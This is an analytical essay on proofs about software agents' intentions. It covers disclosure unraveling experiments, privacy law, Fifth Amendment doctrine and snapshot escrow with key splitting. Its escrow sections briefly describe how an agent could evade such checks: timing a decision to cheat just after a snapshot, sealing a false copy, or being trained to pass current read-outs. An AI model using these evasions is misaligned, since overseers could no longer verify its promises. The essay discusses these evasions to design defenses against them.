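In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested unraveling on 324 people in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5. That player could show the number to a partner or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The partner then guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was, while the first player earned more the higher it was.

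In theory, players should show every number except perhaps a 1, and partners should take silence to mean a 1. Players actually showed 11 percent of their 1s, 44.5 percent of their 2s, more than 80 percent of their 3s and more than 90 percent of their 4s and 5s. When partners never learned whether they had guessed correctly, their guesses after silence averaged between 2.2 and 2.3. These guesses were too high, so players with a 2 did better by hiding it. On average, the players who hid their numbers predicted these guesses accurately.

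Feedback made partners more skeptical, but raising the stakes tenfold did not. When Jin, Luca and Martin revealed the number after every round, guesses after silence averaged 1.90, and in the last 15 rounds they were barely too high. Summary figures about everyone's behavior worked much more slowly.

Lyon may not get this kind of feedback, because it can learn whether an agent that refused a proof keeps its word only by dealing with that agent. If Lyon turns away every agent that refuses, it will never discover that it was too suspicious.

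People may also disclose because they fear suspicion that others don't feel. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran a similar experiment in which some players had two secret numbers and could show both, one or neither. Players with a single number showed 16.5 percent of their 1s and 2s, while players with two showed 33.4 percent. The players with two numbers expected a partner who saw one to become more suspicious about the other. The partners didn't, and their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average of the five possible numbers. An agent that proves some facts and withholds others is always in the same position as a player who shows one of two numbers.

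### Would better reasoners unravel further?

The few relevant tests of language models don't yet show that more capable reasoners carry unraveling further, though one might expect them to, since unraveling requires people to reason about one another's reasoning. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), the senders were models acting as job applicants, insurance claimants and used-car sellers, and other models judged them. Each sender knew 12 or 24 facts. Half were checkable, but each check carried a penalty, and the judge could make at most four in the smaller games and eight in the larger ones.

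In one comparison, the judge saw the truth about every fact the sender disclosed. The sender largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavorable ones instead. In the main tests, judges penalized omissions only a little. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far the judges' guesses about omitted facts fell below the average for such facts, with zero meaning no suspicion. The five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10 in the games with 12 facts. In the games with 24 facts, senders left out at least half of the facts, weighted by importance, yet three of the judges scored within 0.02 of zero.

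GPT-4.1 mini, the only one of the five models that doesn't reason before answering, earned by far the least as a judge, mostly because it paid for too many checks. Its guesses were nearly as accurate as the others'. All five models date from 2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may interpret silence better.

Lack of ability may not be the main obstacle. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested models as advisers whose claims nobody could check. Reasoning models correctly identified what each side wanted in 91 percent of the questions, but none played the theoretical equilibrium unless prompted. Playing it would have been a mistake, because the listener had adjusted to each adviser's habits and wasn't playing the equilibrium either. Whether an agent benefits from treating silence as a sign of guilt also depends on what other agents do.

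Software agents might learn from experience to read silence as a bad sign. Agents that made thousands of deals a day and shared their records would receive the kind of feedback that corrected people's guesses in the laboratory. A market of such agents could unravel faster than a human one, even if none of them had worked out the theory.

### Proofs that people can't afford to refuse

In *Unraveling Privacy*, the law professor Scott Peppet (2011) argued that easier proof would gradually make voluntary disclosure compulsory in practice. At first, disclosure brings a reward. Progressive, an American insurer, cut premiums by up to 25 percent for drivers who agreed to be monitored and drove carefully. A background-check company let job applicants add a verified drug test to their résumés. As more careful drivers accept monitors, an insurer can begin to treat refusal as a sign of bad driving. When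 a biometrics company installed iris scanners in León, Mexico, only convicted criminals had to register at first. The company expected everyone else to volunteer because, one of its executives said, opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

Peppet's clearest example for proofs about minds came from a student who was frustrated that another woman was telling every interviewer she didn't want children in the next five years. This pressured the other female candidates to say the same. Employers couldn't check this claim about an intention, so a candidate who did want children could at least make it too. If candidates could prove their intentions, someone who wanted children would have to reveal that or let employers guess.

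Privacy law usually tries to give people control over their information. Peppet points out that control doesn't help here, because people who can unlock their own records can be pressured to do so.

Peppet doesn't think unraveling will always be complete. Before nutrition labels were required in the United States, low-fat salad dressings had them and fattier ones didn't, perhaps because shoppers couldn't tell how much fat an unlabeled dressing might contain. At colleges that didn't require SAT scores, Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonably good ones, possibly because many people in those groups considered the test unfair. But Peppet doubts that such limits will protect people from insurers and employers, who know how to interpret a refusal.

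Cooper (2023), in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, sees little unraveling among firms. IKEA advertises the price of its bookcases, but not what it does with its customers' data. If customers cared about privacy, firms with the best practices should advertise them. Cooper suggests several reasons why they don't. Customers may not care enough to pay for better privacy, or may not believe what firms tell them. They can rarely find out whether a firm has kept its word, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices such claims in the United States, usually can't impose large penalties for a first deception.

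Most of these obstacles would disappear if a firm could easily prove what it does with data, so the silence of today's firms is weak evidence of how firms would behave in a market with such proofs. Indifference would remain an obstacle, because a firm could still safely say nothing about a fact that nobody cares about.

### Cheaper proofs and fewer excuses

Selective disclosure protects privacy by letting an agent prove one fact about its intentions without revealing anything else. But this also removes its best excuse for refusing, which was that it would have to reveal too much. Hardly anyone would agree to reveal their whole mind, so an agent that refuses to do so doesn't look guilty. It has a much weaker excuse for refusing to give a proof that reveals only one bit.

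In the model with a disclosure cost, suppose scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the only cost of proving a score is the harm from whatever else the proof exposes.

| Harm from each disclosure | Who stays silent | Value of silence | What an agent with a score of 30 gets | Average harm per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Below 80 | 40 | 40, by staying silent | 8 |
| 25 | Below 50 | 25 | 25, by staying silent | 12.5 |
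| 10 | Below 20 | 10 | 20, by disclosing | 8 |
| 2 | Below 4 | 2 | 28, by disclosing | 1.9 |

When the harm from each disclosure falls from 40 to 10, four times as many agents disclose, so the total harm stays the same. When each disclosure does 25 in harm, the total is higher than at either 40 or 10. So a method that exposes somewhat less than a full inspection can leave agents worse off as a group, while one that exposes almost nothing leaves them much better off. An agent with a score of 30 does best when disclosure is so harmful that most agents refuse.

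These figures leave out the gains from better-informed deals, which are the reason for proving a promise. They also leave out any objection an agent might have to revealing the score itself. If the fact being proved is itself private, such as a wish to have children, even a perfect zero-knowledge proof exposes it, and the option of giving such a proof makes refusal more suspicious.

### Rules against asking and inferring

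One response is to forbid the question, as American law does by barring employers from asking job applicants about disabilities. The economist Robert Frank used questions about marriage and children to explain why such a ban isn't enough. Applicants with the answer an employer prefers will volunteer it, and the employer will draw conclusions about those who don't.

Lawmakers can also forbid people to volunteer the information. American banks may not publicize the results of their official examinations, because if some did, customers would flee any bank that kept quiet. Peppet thinks a similar ban on what individuals may say about themselves would be unconstitutional in the United States.

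He thinks forbidding the use of the answer is more promising, because people with good news then have no reason to share it. The main precedent is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide whom to cover. Congress considered the law for more than a decade, and many people doubted that regulators could fully enforce it. Such a ban has to cover rewards as well as penalties. If an insurer can't charge people more for refusing a test but can give a discount to those who pass it, the people who refuse are still at a disadvantage.

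Such a ban could cover facts that have little to do with the swap, like the agent's political loyalties. It can't cover the promise itself, since the reason Lyon asks whether Turin will ship is to act on the answer. Even with a ban, Lyon might find a substitute for the forbidden fact. For example, some American colleges promise to ignore applicants' need for financial aid, but they can admit more of the applicants who commit early, and those applicants tend to need less aid.

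Another approach is to make some facts impossible to prove. James Miller and Lixin Gao proposed that presidents keep encrypted diaries that nobody, not even the president, could open until after the president's death. Withholding such a diary wouldn't look like an admission, because the president would have no choice. Similarly, if an association of hospitals signs only a short list of predicates and its members accept no others, they can infer nothing from an agent's silence about anything else. But a general-purpose proof system can prove almost any property of a committed mind, so agents with good news could offer unapproved proofs to partners outside the association. The restriction is more secure if Turin publicly commits only to its loading-dock agent, the same precaution that protects it from loyalty tests.

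Finally, Lyon could promise not to hold a refusal against anyone. Judges in American criminal trials give juries a similar instruction about defendants who don't testify. But no one else can see whether Lyon has drawn an inference from a refusal, and it can always act on one by turning down a deal and claiming to be short of stock, or by offering slightly worse terms.

A software verifier could promise more credibly than a person not to penalize a refusal. Lyon could use the method that Canetti and colleagues devised for auctions to commit to hidden rules and prove that they treat a refusal exactly as if nobody had asked. An inspector could also send Lyon two copies of the same agent, have only one refuse the requested proof, and compare the offers, which is a cleaner test than anyone can run with two people. But Lyon's rules might still respond to a trait that is common among agents that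 refuse, such as the make of their software.

Even a promise that Lyon kept would be expensive. Suppose proofs are free and Lyon values every silent agent at 50, the average of all agents. Agents who score above 50 will prove their scores to get more, and the rest will stay silent. The silent agents are worth only 25 on average, so Lyon overpays for them by an average of 25 each. Lyon could break even by ignoring proofs and offering everyone 50, but the best agents would then go to a competitor that rewarded their proofs. Lyon can afford the promise only if it binds competitors too, which is why the rule on genetic information applies to every health insurer.

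## Proofs demanded by the state

If Turin's agent refuses to prove something, the worst Lyon can do is take its business elsewhere, whereas a court can send people to prison for defying an order.

States would have many uses for proofs about minds, because criminal law often depends on what someone intended. Suppose Nora, who runs purchasing for an American hospital, sells a pallet of expired drugs. She committed fraud if she meant to deceive the buyer, but not if she misread the labels. Suppose also that a device publishes a cryptographic commitment to her state of mind every day. Nobody can build such a device for a human brain, though a mind that ran as software could publish these commitments. With the device, Nora could prove in zero knowledge that on the day of the sale she had no plan to deceive anyone. Prosecutors might ask a judge to order her to produce this proof, arguing that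 it reveals only one bit.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to be witnesses against themselves in criminal cases. It applies when the government compels a communication that is both incriminating and "testimonial", meaning it asserts a fact or discloses information. Most disputes are about what counts as testimonial.

### Blood, papers and safes

In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a blood sample that a doctor had taken from a suspected drunk driver who objected. Blood is physical evidence, and the man was only a donor. Courts treat fingerprints, handwriting samples and police lineups the same way. But the Court warned that a lie detector test may be a way to get testimony, even though it measures bodily responses that the suspect may be unable to control.

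*Fisher v. United States* (1976) concerned tax documents that accountants had prepared. The Fifth Amendment didn't protect the contents, because the government hadn't made the taxpayers create them. But the Court recognized that a person who hands over papers can implicitly admit that they exist, that he has them and that he believes they are the ones requested. It enforced the demand anyway, under what is now called the foregone conclusion doctrine, because the government already knew these things and wasn't relying on the taxpayers to tell the truth.

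In *Doe v. United States* (1988), the government wanted a man to sign a form allowing foreign banks to release the records of any accounts he might have. The majority held that signing wasn't testimony, because the form didn't admit that any account existed. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the government could sometimes make a suspect surrender the key to a strongbox, but could not make him reveal the combination to a wall safe. He repeated the comparison in his majority opinion in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). A subpoena had asked for 11 categories of documents, and the recipient had produced 13,120 pages. Selecting them had required so much use of his own mind that Stevens likened it to telling an interrogator the combination.

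### Two thumbs

Software would do most of the work of producing Nora's proof, so it matters whether testimony requires mental effort. American appeals courts have considered a similar question in cases about phones that unlock with a fingerprint.

In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Payne* (2024), a handcuffed parolee refused to give his passcode and, by his account, an officer then grabbed his thumb and pressed it to the phone. The judges ruled that this was not testimony because it required no "cognitive exertion" and the officer could have done the same thing to an unconscious man.

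Nine months later, the D.C. Circuit (2025) decided *United States v. Brown*. An FBI agent had ordered a suspect in the 2021 attack on the Capitol to open his phone, and the suspect had put his thumb on it. The judges held that this was testimony because it showed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it, and showed which finger worked. They compared it to taking a lie detector test and to saying a password aloud.

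The D.C. Circuit considers the two rulings consistent, since the officer in California chose the thumb and moved it himself. The Ninth Circuit had also said its answer might have differed if the parolee had had to pick the finger. But the reasoning in the two rulings could lead to different results for Nora. If mental effort matters more, she resembles the parolee, because an officer could press the button that starts the proof. If it matters more whether the act itself discloses someone's thoughts, her case is different from his, because the proof discloses something about her intentions.

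In CAFE's *The Thumb the Thought and the Fifth*, the law professor Nita Farahany suggests sorting evidence by the mental process behind it, into evidence that identifies a person, automatic responses, stored knowledge, and knowledge the person communicates. She is most troubled by involuntary signals that reveal memories, such as the P300 wave, which a brain produces when it recognizes an image. A proof computed by software from Nora's stored record would raise the same difficulty.

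The Supreme Court hasn't settled any of this. It declined to hear a New Jersey case about phone passcodes in 2021, according to Mealey's *Supreme Court Won't Hear 5th Amendment Suit Over Compelling Phone Passcode* (2021). It also declined Utah's request to review a ruling that protects spoken passcodes, as iDrop News reports in *Can Police Make You Unlock Your iPhone?* Its 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* involved phone location data, but Law360's *How Justices Stayed Off The Geofence In Location Data Case* describes a ruling on searches under the Fourth Amendment, which doesn't deal with self-incrimination.

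Lower courts remain divided. Several federal trial courts have reached the same conclusion as the Ninth Circuit, according to the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* The D.C. Circuit sent its case back to the trial court to decide whether to overturn any convictions, but Lexipol's *Compelling a Thumbprint to Unlock Phone Violated Fifth Amendment* reports that a presidential pardon ended the proceedings first.

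None of these courts decides whether something is testimony by how much it reveals. *Opening Pandora's Phone* points out that courts commonly protect a passcode as simple as 1-1-1-1, while some give no protection to a fingerprint that opens the same phone. The Ninth Circuit likewise said that if an act isn't testimony, the amount of incriminating information that follows from it makes little difference. A suspect's "yes" to "did you do it?" is testimony even though it gives only one bit.

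### Britain and Strasbourg

Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, British police can get a judge's permission to order someone to hand over an encryption key or a readable copy of the encrypted data. Refusing can bring up to two years in prison, or up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights said that the right against self-incrimination doesn't cover evidence that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood, breath and documents seized under a warrant. But in *Funke v. France* (1993), it had found that France violated a man's rights by punishing him for not producing bank records that customs officers merely believed to exist. Nora's record already exists, as a document does, but the proof won't exist unless she makes it, so a European court could decide either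 that the order violates her right or that it doesn't.

### Orders the government can check

In *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022), Cohen, Scheffler and Varia tried to make the foregone conclusion doctrine exact with ideas from cryptography. In their view, anyone who obeys an order implicitly tells the government "I can do it" and "I did do it", and the government shouldn't have to take the person's word for either. So it should specify a test and order the person to do anything that passes, rather than order a particular act.

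The government's evidence *E* rules out some possible combinations of the person's mind *R* and the outside world *N*, and leaves others open. A test *V* is demonstrable if there is some practical action *A* such that

*V* accepts *A* for every (*R*, *N*) consistent with *E*.

The action may use the person's memory, but the same instructions have to work in every case consistent with the evidence. The government then knows in advance that the person can pass, and it can check afterward whether she did.

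Suppose police hold Nora's encrypted laptop. They can show that she knows the password, but they don't know what it is or what the laptop contains. They would instruct her to "type the password you remember" and test whether the laptop displays readable files. Perhaps the password is "heron" and the laptop contains invoices, or the password is "otter" and the laptop contains love letters. The instruction works in both cases, so the test is demonstrable. If she might never have known the password, the instruction could fail, so the government can't use this test.

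A person can pass a test without giving the government what it wants. Cohen and colleagues say that a test entails a goal if the government can work out, from any action that passes, what it would have obtained if the person had done exactly what it wanted. If Nora's laptop has only one password, any way of unlocking it displays the same files, so the test entails the goal of reading them.

But some encryption software accepts a "duress" password, which opens a harmless set of files. Nora may then pass the test with either password. In 2014, the highest court in Massachusetts approved an order forbidding a defendant to enter a fake password. Cohen and colleagues object that nobody could check whether he obeyed, so the order relied on his honesty. If police already know that a certain file is on Nora's laptop, they can make finding it part of the test, and the duress password would fail.

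This freedom doesn't extend to destroying the data. SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged an Atlanta man with destroying property to prevent its seizure, alleging that he gave border agents a code that wiped his phone. He is contesting the charge, and his lawyers argue that the seizure itself was unlawful.

### An order to prove innocence

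Cohen and colleagues don't discuss proofs about intentions, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. Suppose the test accepts only a valid proof that Nora's committed record contains no plan to deceive. The government would need this proof only if its evidence left open whether she is innocent or guilty. She can pass if she is innocent, but has essentially no chance if she is guilty, because the proof system is sound. No action would pass the test in both cases, so the test isn't demonstrable. If the government already knew that she was innocent, the test would be demonstrable but unnecessary.

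The order therefore seems to demand testimony, however little the proof reveals. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the claim, and here the claim is "I did not intend this", which is what a prosecutor would ask her about on the witness stand. Guilty people would get the same order, and their failure to comply would incriminate them, though a prosecutor might argue that a proof of innocence can't incriminate anyone.

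Prosecutors could instead require Nora to prove whether the record contains such a plan and accept either answer, so that she could comply in both cases. Cohen and colleagues show that if the evidence establishes that someone can open a binding commitment, the government can require her to open it, and can also obtain any function *f* of the committed secret. They prove this for commitments that are impossible to open to two different values, and expect it to hold for ones like Pedersen's, where this is only computationally infeasible. If *f* is "was there a plan to deceive?", the commitments that make a mind's promises believable would also let the state compel it to answer that question.

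That result covers only implicit testimony. Cohen and colleagues accept that the government can't compel explicit testimony even when it already knows the answer, and a proof that Nora planned a fraud looks much like a confession. The Ninth Circuit suggested that if officers had made the parolee search his phone for pictures of his own drug dealing, the search might have been testimony, even though the pictures already existed. A court could still treat Nora's record like the papers in *Fisher*, especially if she created it voluntarily, so this version of the order is harder to rule out.

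The government would have more trouble getting a proof from someone who had never made a commitment. Cohen and colleagues prove that no demonstrable test can ensure that a person commits to a secret the government doesn't know, because she could commit to a row of zeros instead. This gives Turin another reason to commit publicly only to its loading-dock agent.

### Does silence help the innocent?

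A right to silence benefits guilty people, but critics since Jeremy Bentham have doubted that it benefits innocent people. Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein replied in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000) that if juries hold silence against suspects, guilty people will tell false stories that resemble the true stories of the innocent, and juries will trust all such stories less. With a right to silence, some guilty people will find it safer to say nothing.

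Here is an example with invented numbers. Police question 400 suspects, of whom 300 are guilty. The police can disprove a false alibi 70 percent of the time and never disprove a true one. A witness later identifies 60 percent of the guilty suspects and mistakenly identifies 5 of the 100 innocent ones. Juries convict when they think guilt is more than 90 percent likely.

If juries treat silence as guilt, all 400 suspects give an alibi. Police disprove 210 of the false alibis. The witness identifies 54 of the other 90 guilty suspects, along with the 5 innocent ones. Juries can't tell which of these 59 people are guilty, and they convict all of them because 92 percent are.

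If juries ignore silence, a guilty suspect who says nothing has a 60 percent chance of conviction, because the verdict depends on the witness. If he gives an alibi, the chance is 70 percent, even if juries believe every alibi that police can't disprove. Guilty suspects therefore stay silent. Only innocent suspects give alibis, so juries believe those alibis despite the witness's testimony.

| | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted |
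|---|---|---|
| Juries treat silence as guilt | 264 of 300 | 5 of 100 |
| Juries ignore silence | 180 of 300 | 0 of 100 |

The right saves 5 innocent people and frees 84 guilty ones, or about 17 guilty people for each innocent person. William Blackstone was willing to accept ten. With other numbers, the trade could look much better or much worse.

Critics such as Stephanos Bibas and Gordon Van Kessel doubt that real suspects behave this way. In American studies from the 1990s, about four in five suspects waived their rights and talked to the police, including many guilty people who would have been better off staying silent. Most convictions come from plea bargains, in which no jury compares the stories.

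A partial test came in 1995, when courts in England and Wales began to let juries draw conclusions from a suspect's silence. The European Court of Human Rights accepts this, as long as a conviction doesn't rest solely or mainly on silence. Home Office researchers found that the share of suspects who refused to answer any questions fell from 10 to 6 percent, while the share who confessed stayed at about 55 percent. This fits Seidmann and Stein's model, since the suspects who no longer stayed silent apparently told stories instead of confessing, but it doesn't show that juries became less willing to believe innocent people.

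The Supreme Court's ruling in *Griffin v. California* (1965) still bars American prosecutors and judges from telling jurors to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt.

Proofs that are easy to produce would weaken Seidmann and Stein's argument, because guilty people can't imitate a proof of innocence as they can an alibi. If all 100 innocent suspects had proofs, juries could acquit them whether or not the guilty stayed silent. But suppose ten of them have no proof, perhaps because they never committed to a record or because the proof would expose something else. A jury that knew only that a suspect had no proof would think guilt 97 percent likely, since 300 of the 310 people without one are guilty. Unraveling would occur here too, because the jury would treat silence as enough evidence of guilt to send all 310 to prison without hearing from the witness.

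*Griffin* would then matter most to innocent people who can't prove their innocence, and it might not protect them well. Jurors who knew that innocent defendants usually clear themselves wouldn't need a prosecutor to point out the missing proof. The rule also covers only defendants who don't testify. If one of the ten gave her alibi in court, the prosecutor could probably ask why she hadn't proved it, unless courts extended the rule to missing proofs. In civil cases, the Supreme Court has allowed inferences from silence since *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), so a buyer who sued Nora might be able to use her refusal against her.

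### The case for ordering a proof

An innocent person who wants to prove her innocence doesn't need to be ordered to, though she does need courts to accept the proof. An order could help people who are afraid to volunteer. For example, a gang member might only be able to clear himself by proving something that implicates a friend, and he would be safer if everyone knew he was forced to do it. Reliable answers from everyone could also help police drop mistaken suspicions sooner and catch more criminals.

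The strongest argument for such proofs is that current searches expose far more. In the D.C. Circuit case, agents photographed text messages on the unlocked phone, and an analyst later extracted its data. Under a warrant limited to one predicate, police could learn only whether the owner had written to anyone about expired drugs in March, and years of other messages would stay unread. The Fourth Amendment requires warrants to describe what police are looking for, and a predicate can describe it very exactly. The judge would also have to limit the number of questions, or police could narrow down a secret as Lyon did with Turin's reserve price.

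But if each search is quick and exposes little, police have less reason to limit searches to people they already suspect. Suppose a read-out for fraud wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred. If police tested 100,000 people to find ten fraudsters, they would also flag about 1,000 innocent people. Requiring evidence against a particular person before each search, even one that reveals only one bit, would prevent this.

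American law already lets the state compel some testimony. The Fifth Amendment doesn't protect people from having to incriminate others. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors can also compel self-incriminating testimony if they give up the right to use it, or anything they learn from it, against the witness. A court could apply the same rule to a proof needed to stop an attack or free someone wrongly imprisoned. Prosecutors would then have to show that any later case against the witness rested on independent evidence.

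### Minds without legal personhood

The Fifth Amendment protects a "person", and American courts would currently treat an agent like Turin's as property and its memory as records. Even legal personhood might not protect the agent, because corporations count as persons for many purposes but have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee in charge of a company's records must hand them over even if doing so incriminates him. A hospital subpoenaed for its agent's files would therefore have little basis for refusing on these grounds, even if it had promised the agent privacy.

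The law is less clear when an agent works for one person. Nora might tell an AI assistant everything she plans, and the assistant could then prove facts about those plans. *Fisher* suggests that what she voluntarily told it would have no more protection than a diary. Unlike a diary, though, the assistant can answer questions, so a court would have to decide whether its proof was her testimony, a separate witness's testimony or a machine's output.

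If the law did recognize a digital mind as a person, the distinction between physical evidence and testimony would be hard to apply. Police who had the mind's unencrypted files could run the predicate on them without its cooperation, just as the officer used the parolee's thumb. Because the mind would exert no effort, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might give it no protection, but the comparison with lie detectors might give it some, since the files would reveal its thoughts. Encryption would protect the files only if nobody else held a key, and an escrow arrangement might require someone else to hold one.

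No court has faced the question of whether immunity given to one copy of a mind also covers the others. The question would arise if prosecutors gave one copy immunity and made it prove what it had planned before the copies separated, because the proof would also be true of the others. If the immunity covered every copy, a guilty mind could try to protect them all by getting immunity for one. Otherwise, prosecutors could get around any copy's right to silence by questioning another.

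## Snapshots opened only in a dispute

Snapshot escrow gives other people a key to a copy of a digital mind, but lets them use the key only if someone later claims that the mind made a promise in bad faith.

When Turin's agent promises to ship, software copies its whole state, encrypts the copy and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. Several custodians hold parts of the key. If the truck arrives, nobody reads the copy, and the custodians destroy the key a month later. If it doesn't, Lyon can dispute the promise, and an agreed procedure opens the copy and checks whether the agent meant to keep the promise when it made it.

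Most copies stay sealed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 promises are lies, and partners dispute a fifth of the lies and 2 percent of the honest promises. Examiners then open 29 copies and leave 971 unread, including those for 40 of the 50 lies. The arrangement therefore works only if the prospect of an examination stops most liars from making promises.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a lie gains Turin 10, a partner disputes it with probability 0.2, and the examination then detects it with probability 0.9. The chance of getting caught is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If Turin keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty must exceed 10/0.18, or about 56, for Turin to lose on average by lying. In general, the penalty must exceed *G*/(*qd*), where *G* is the gain, *q* is the probability of a dispute, and *d* is the probability that the examination then detects the lie.

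Turin should deposit this money in advance, because a software agent may own nothing and its owner could deny responsibility. Tying up more than five times the possible gain is expensive. But a missing truck is hard to overlook, and if Lyon disputed 90 percent of such lies, a penalty of 12.5 would be enough. Some broken promises are much harder to notice. If Turin promised not to pass on Lyon's prices and Lyon disputed only one lie in fifty, the penalty would have to exceed 555.

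Mistaken verdicts raise the required penalty further. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for disputing the results of computations run on rented computers, and its penalty formula allows for honest parties who lose disputes. Suppose partners dispute honest promises as often as lies, and examiners wrongly condemn one in ten of the honest agents they examine. Honest agents then pay the penalty with probability 0.02, and it has to be above 10/(0.18 − 0.02), or 62.5. At that penalty, an honest agent expects to lose 1.25 on every promise, so it will stop making promises that gain it less than that.

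Lyon might dispute an honest promise just to get a rival examined. To discourage this, Yao and colleagues require the challenger to put up a deposit too. Suppose a dispute costs Lyon 5. If the examiners find a lie, Lyon receives half of a penalty of 60, and if they find nothing, it loses a deposit of 10. If examiners catch 90 percent of lies and honest agents always pass, Lyon expects to gain 21 by disputing a lie and to lose 15 by disputing an honest promise. It should therefore dispute only if it thinks the chance of a lie is above about 42 percent.

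Their system also audits some results at random. If examiners opened one undisputed copy in ten, the chance of opening any given lie would rise from 0.2 to 0.28, and a penalty of 40 would be enough. But they would open about 97 of the 971 undisputed copies.

The examination shows whether the promise was sincere, not whether Turin had a good excuse for breaking it. An agent that made a sincere promise would pass even if it later changed its mind or the hospital's staff edited its notes. The hospitals therefore need a separate penalty for breaking a promise, or a second snapshot at midnight.

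### Splitting the key

If one custodian held the whole key, a single bribe or burglary could expose every snapshot in its care. Secret sharing divides the key among *n* custodians so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. According to *Maximal Extractable Value (MEV) Protection on a DAG* (2022), Shamir's scheme was one of the first such schemes and remains one of the most widely used.

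Suppose the key is 7, and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. Turin picks a random curve whose value at 0 is 7, say *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup>, with arithmetic modulo 101. The custodians receive its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this type, so the first three custodians can calculate its value at 0 as 3 · 12 − 3 · 21 + 34 = 7. The first two alone learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one such curve passes through their two points.

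The best threshold depends on whether theft or loss would be worse. Suppose each custodian has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 10 percent chance of losing its share, independently of the others.

| Custodians needed | Corrupt custodians can open the copy | Too few shares survive to open it |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

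These figures are too optimistic if the custodians all use the same cloud company or answer to the same government.

Rebuilding the key is dangerous because whoever has it can open every copy locked with it. Threshold encryption avoids this by having each custodian use its share to produce a partial decryption of one particular copy. Three of these together open only that copy.

Custodians can also guard against one another's mistakes and sabotage. In *ETHTID* (2021), a council member who receives a bad share can prove it to a coordinator, which then disqualifies the sender. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) requires participants to deposit money to discourage misconduct. Neither measure would catch three custodians who secretly opened a copy together, since they would have no reason to report it and could do it without leaving a public trace.

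### Sealing the right copy

A liar has reason to seal a false, harmless-looking copy. One defense is verifiable encryption, which lets anyone check that an encrypted item is valid, but only a chosen third party can decrypt it. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) explains how this works in an exchange of signatures. Alice sends Bob her encrypted signature, which he can check but not use. The third party steps in only if something goes wrong. If Alice cheats or her computer crashes, the third party decrypts the signature for Bob.

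Turin would have to prove that the sealed copy matches the committed state its agent acts from. Proving this for hundreds of gigabytes of weights could be slow, but the weights seldom change, so the escrow can store them once and add only the agent's notes, instructions and recent inputs for each promise. Alternatively, the hardware that runs the agent could make and sign the copy.

An agent that knows exactly when the hardware makes the copy could wait until just afterward to decide to cheat. Copying at random times between the promise and the delivery would make this harder, but there would be more copies to guard.

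The hospitals should also agree in advance on the one question examiners may ask, such as whether the agent planned to keep the stock, and have a sealed inspector answer it.

Examining an old copy has an advantage over testing an agent before the deal, because Turin can train its agent to pass the read-outs available in 2026 but not the ones researchers will invent in 2027. Examiners can also restart the copy many times, changing one detail of its situation each time, to see what it would have done.

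### Time locks and deletion dates

In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a lock that opens only after a long calculation. To recover the key, someone has to square a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't help. Squaring 2 five times modulo 33, for example, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. This is the same as raising 2 to the power 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that the exponent 12 leaves the same remainder and use that instead. The maker of a real lock knows the factors of the large number, and so can create in moments a lock that takes others years to open.

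It is hard to predict how many years a time lock will last. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle meant to last 35 years, and in 2019 a programmer, Bernard Fabrot, solved it after about three and a half years of computing. A time lock also opens for anyone who does the computation, whether or not there is a dispute, so it can't replace the custodians. It could add a delay after they release their shares, which would give Turin time to object.

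If opening the snapshot takes three of the five key shares, three custodians can make the key unrecoverable by destroying theirs on the deletion date, even if the other two secretly keep their shares. Nobody can prove that they have destroyed every copy of a share, so Turin still has to trust at least three custodians. A short deadline suits the hospitals, since Lyon will know by morning whether the truck has come. A promise of secrecy might need a deadline years away, and by then the encryption could weaken and the custodians could change hands.

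### Re-running only what someone disputes

No one has put a mind in escrow like this, but some systems already accept the result of a computation without checking it and re-run the computation only if someone objects. They rely on an observation by Ran Canetti and colleagues in 2013. If two computers run the same computation from the same state and end in different states, there must be a first step at which they diverged. A referee with very little computing power can find that step by comparing hashes of their states, then redo it to see which computer was wrong.

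*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to neural networks. Two providers train the same model and log hashes of its state as they go. If their results differ, they narrow the dispute to a single training step, then to a single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Redoing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. With 20 saved states at each level, the providers repeat less than 6 percent of the training to settle a dispute. If at least one provider is honest, the referee will accept the right result.

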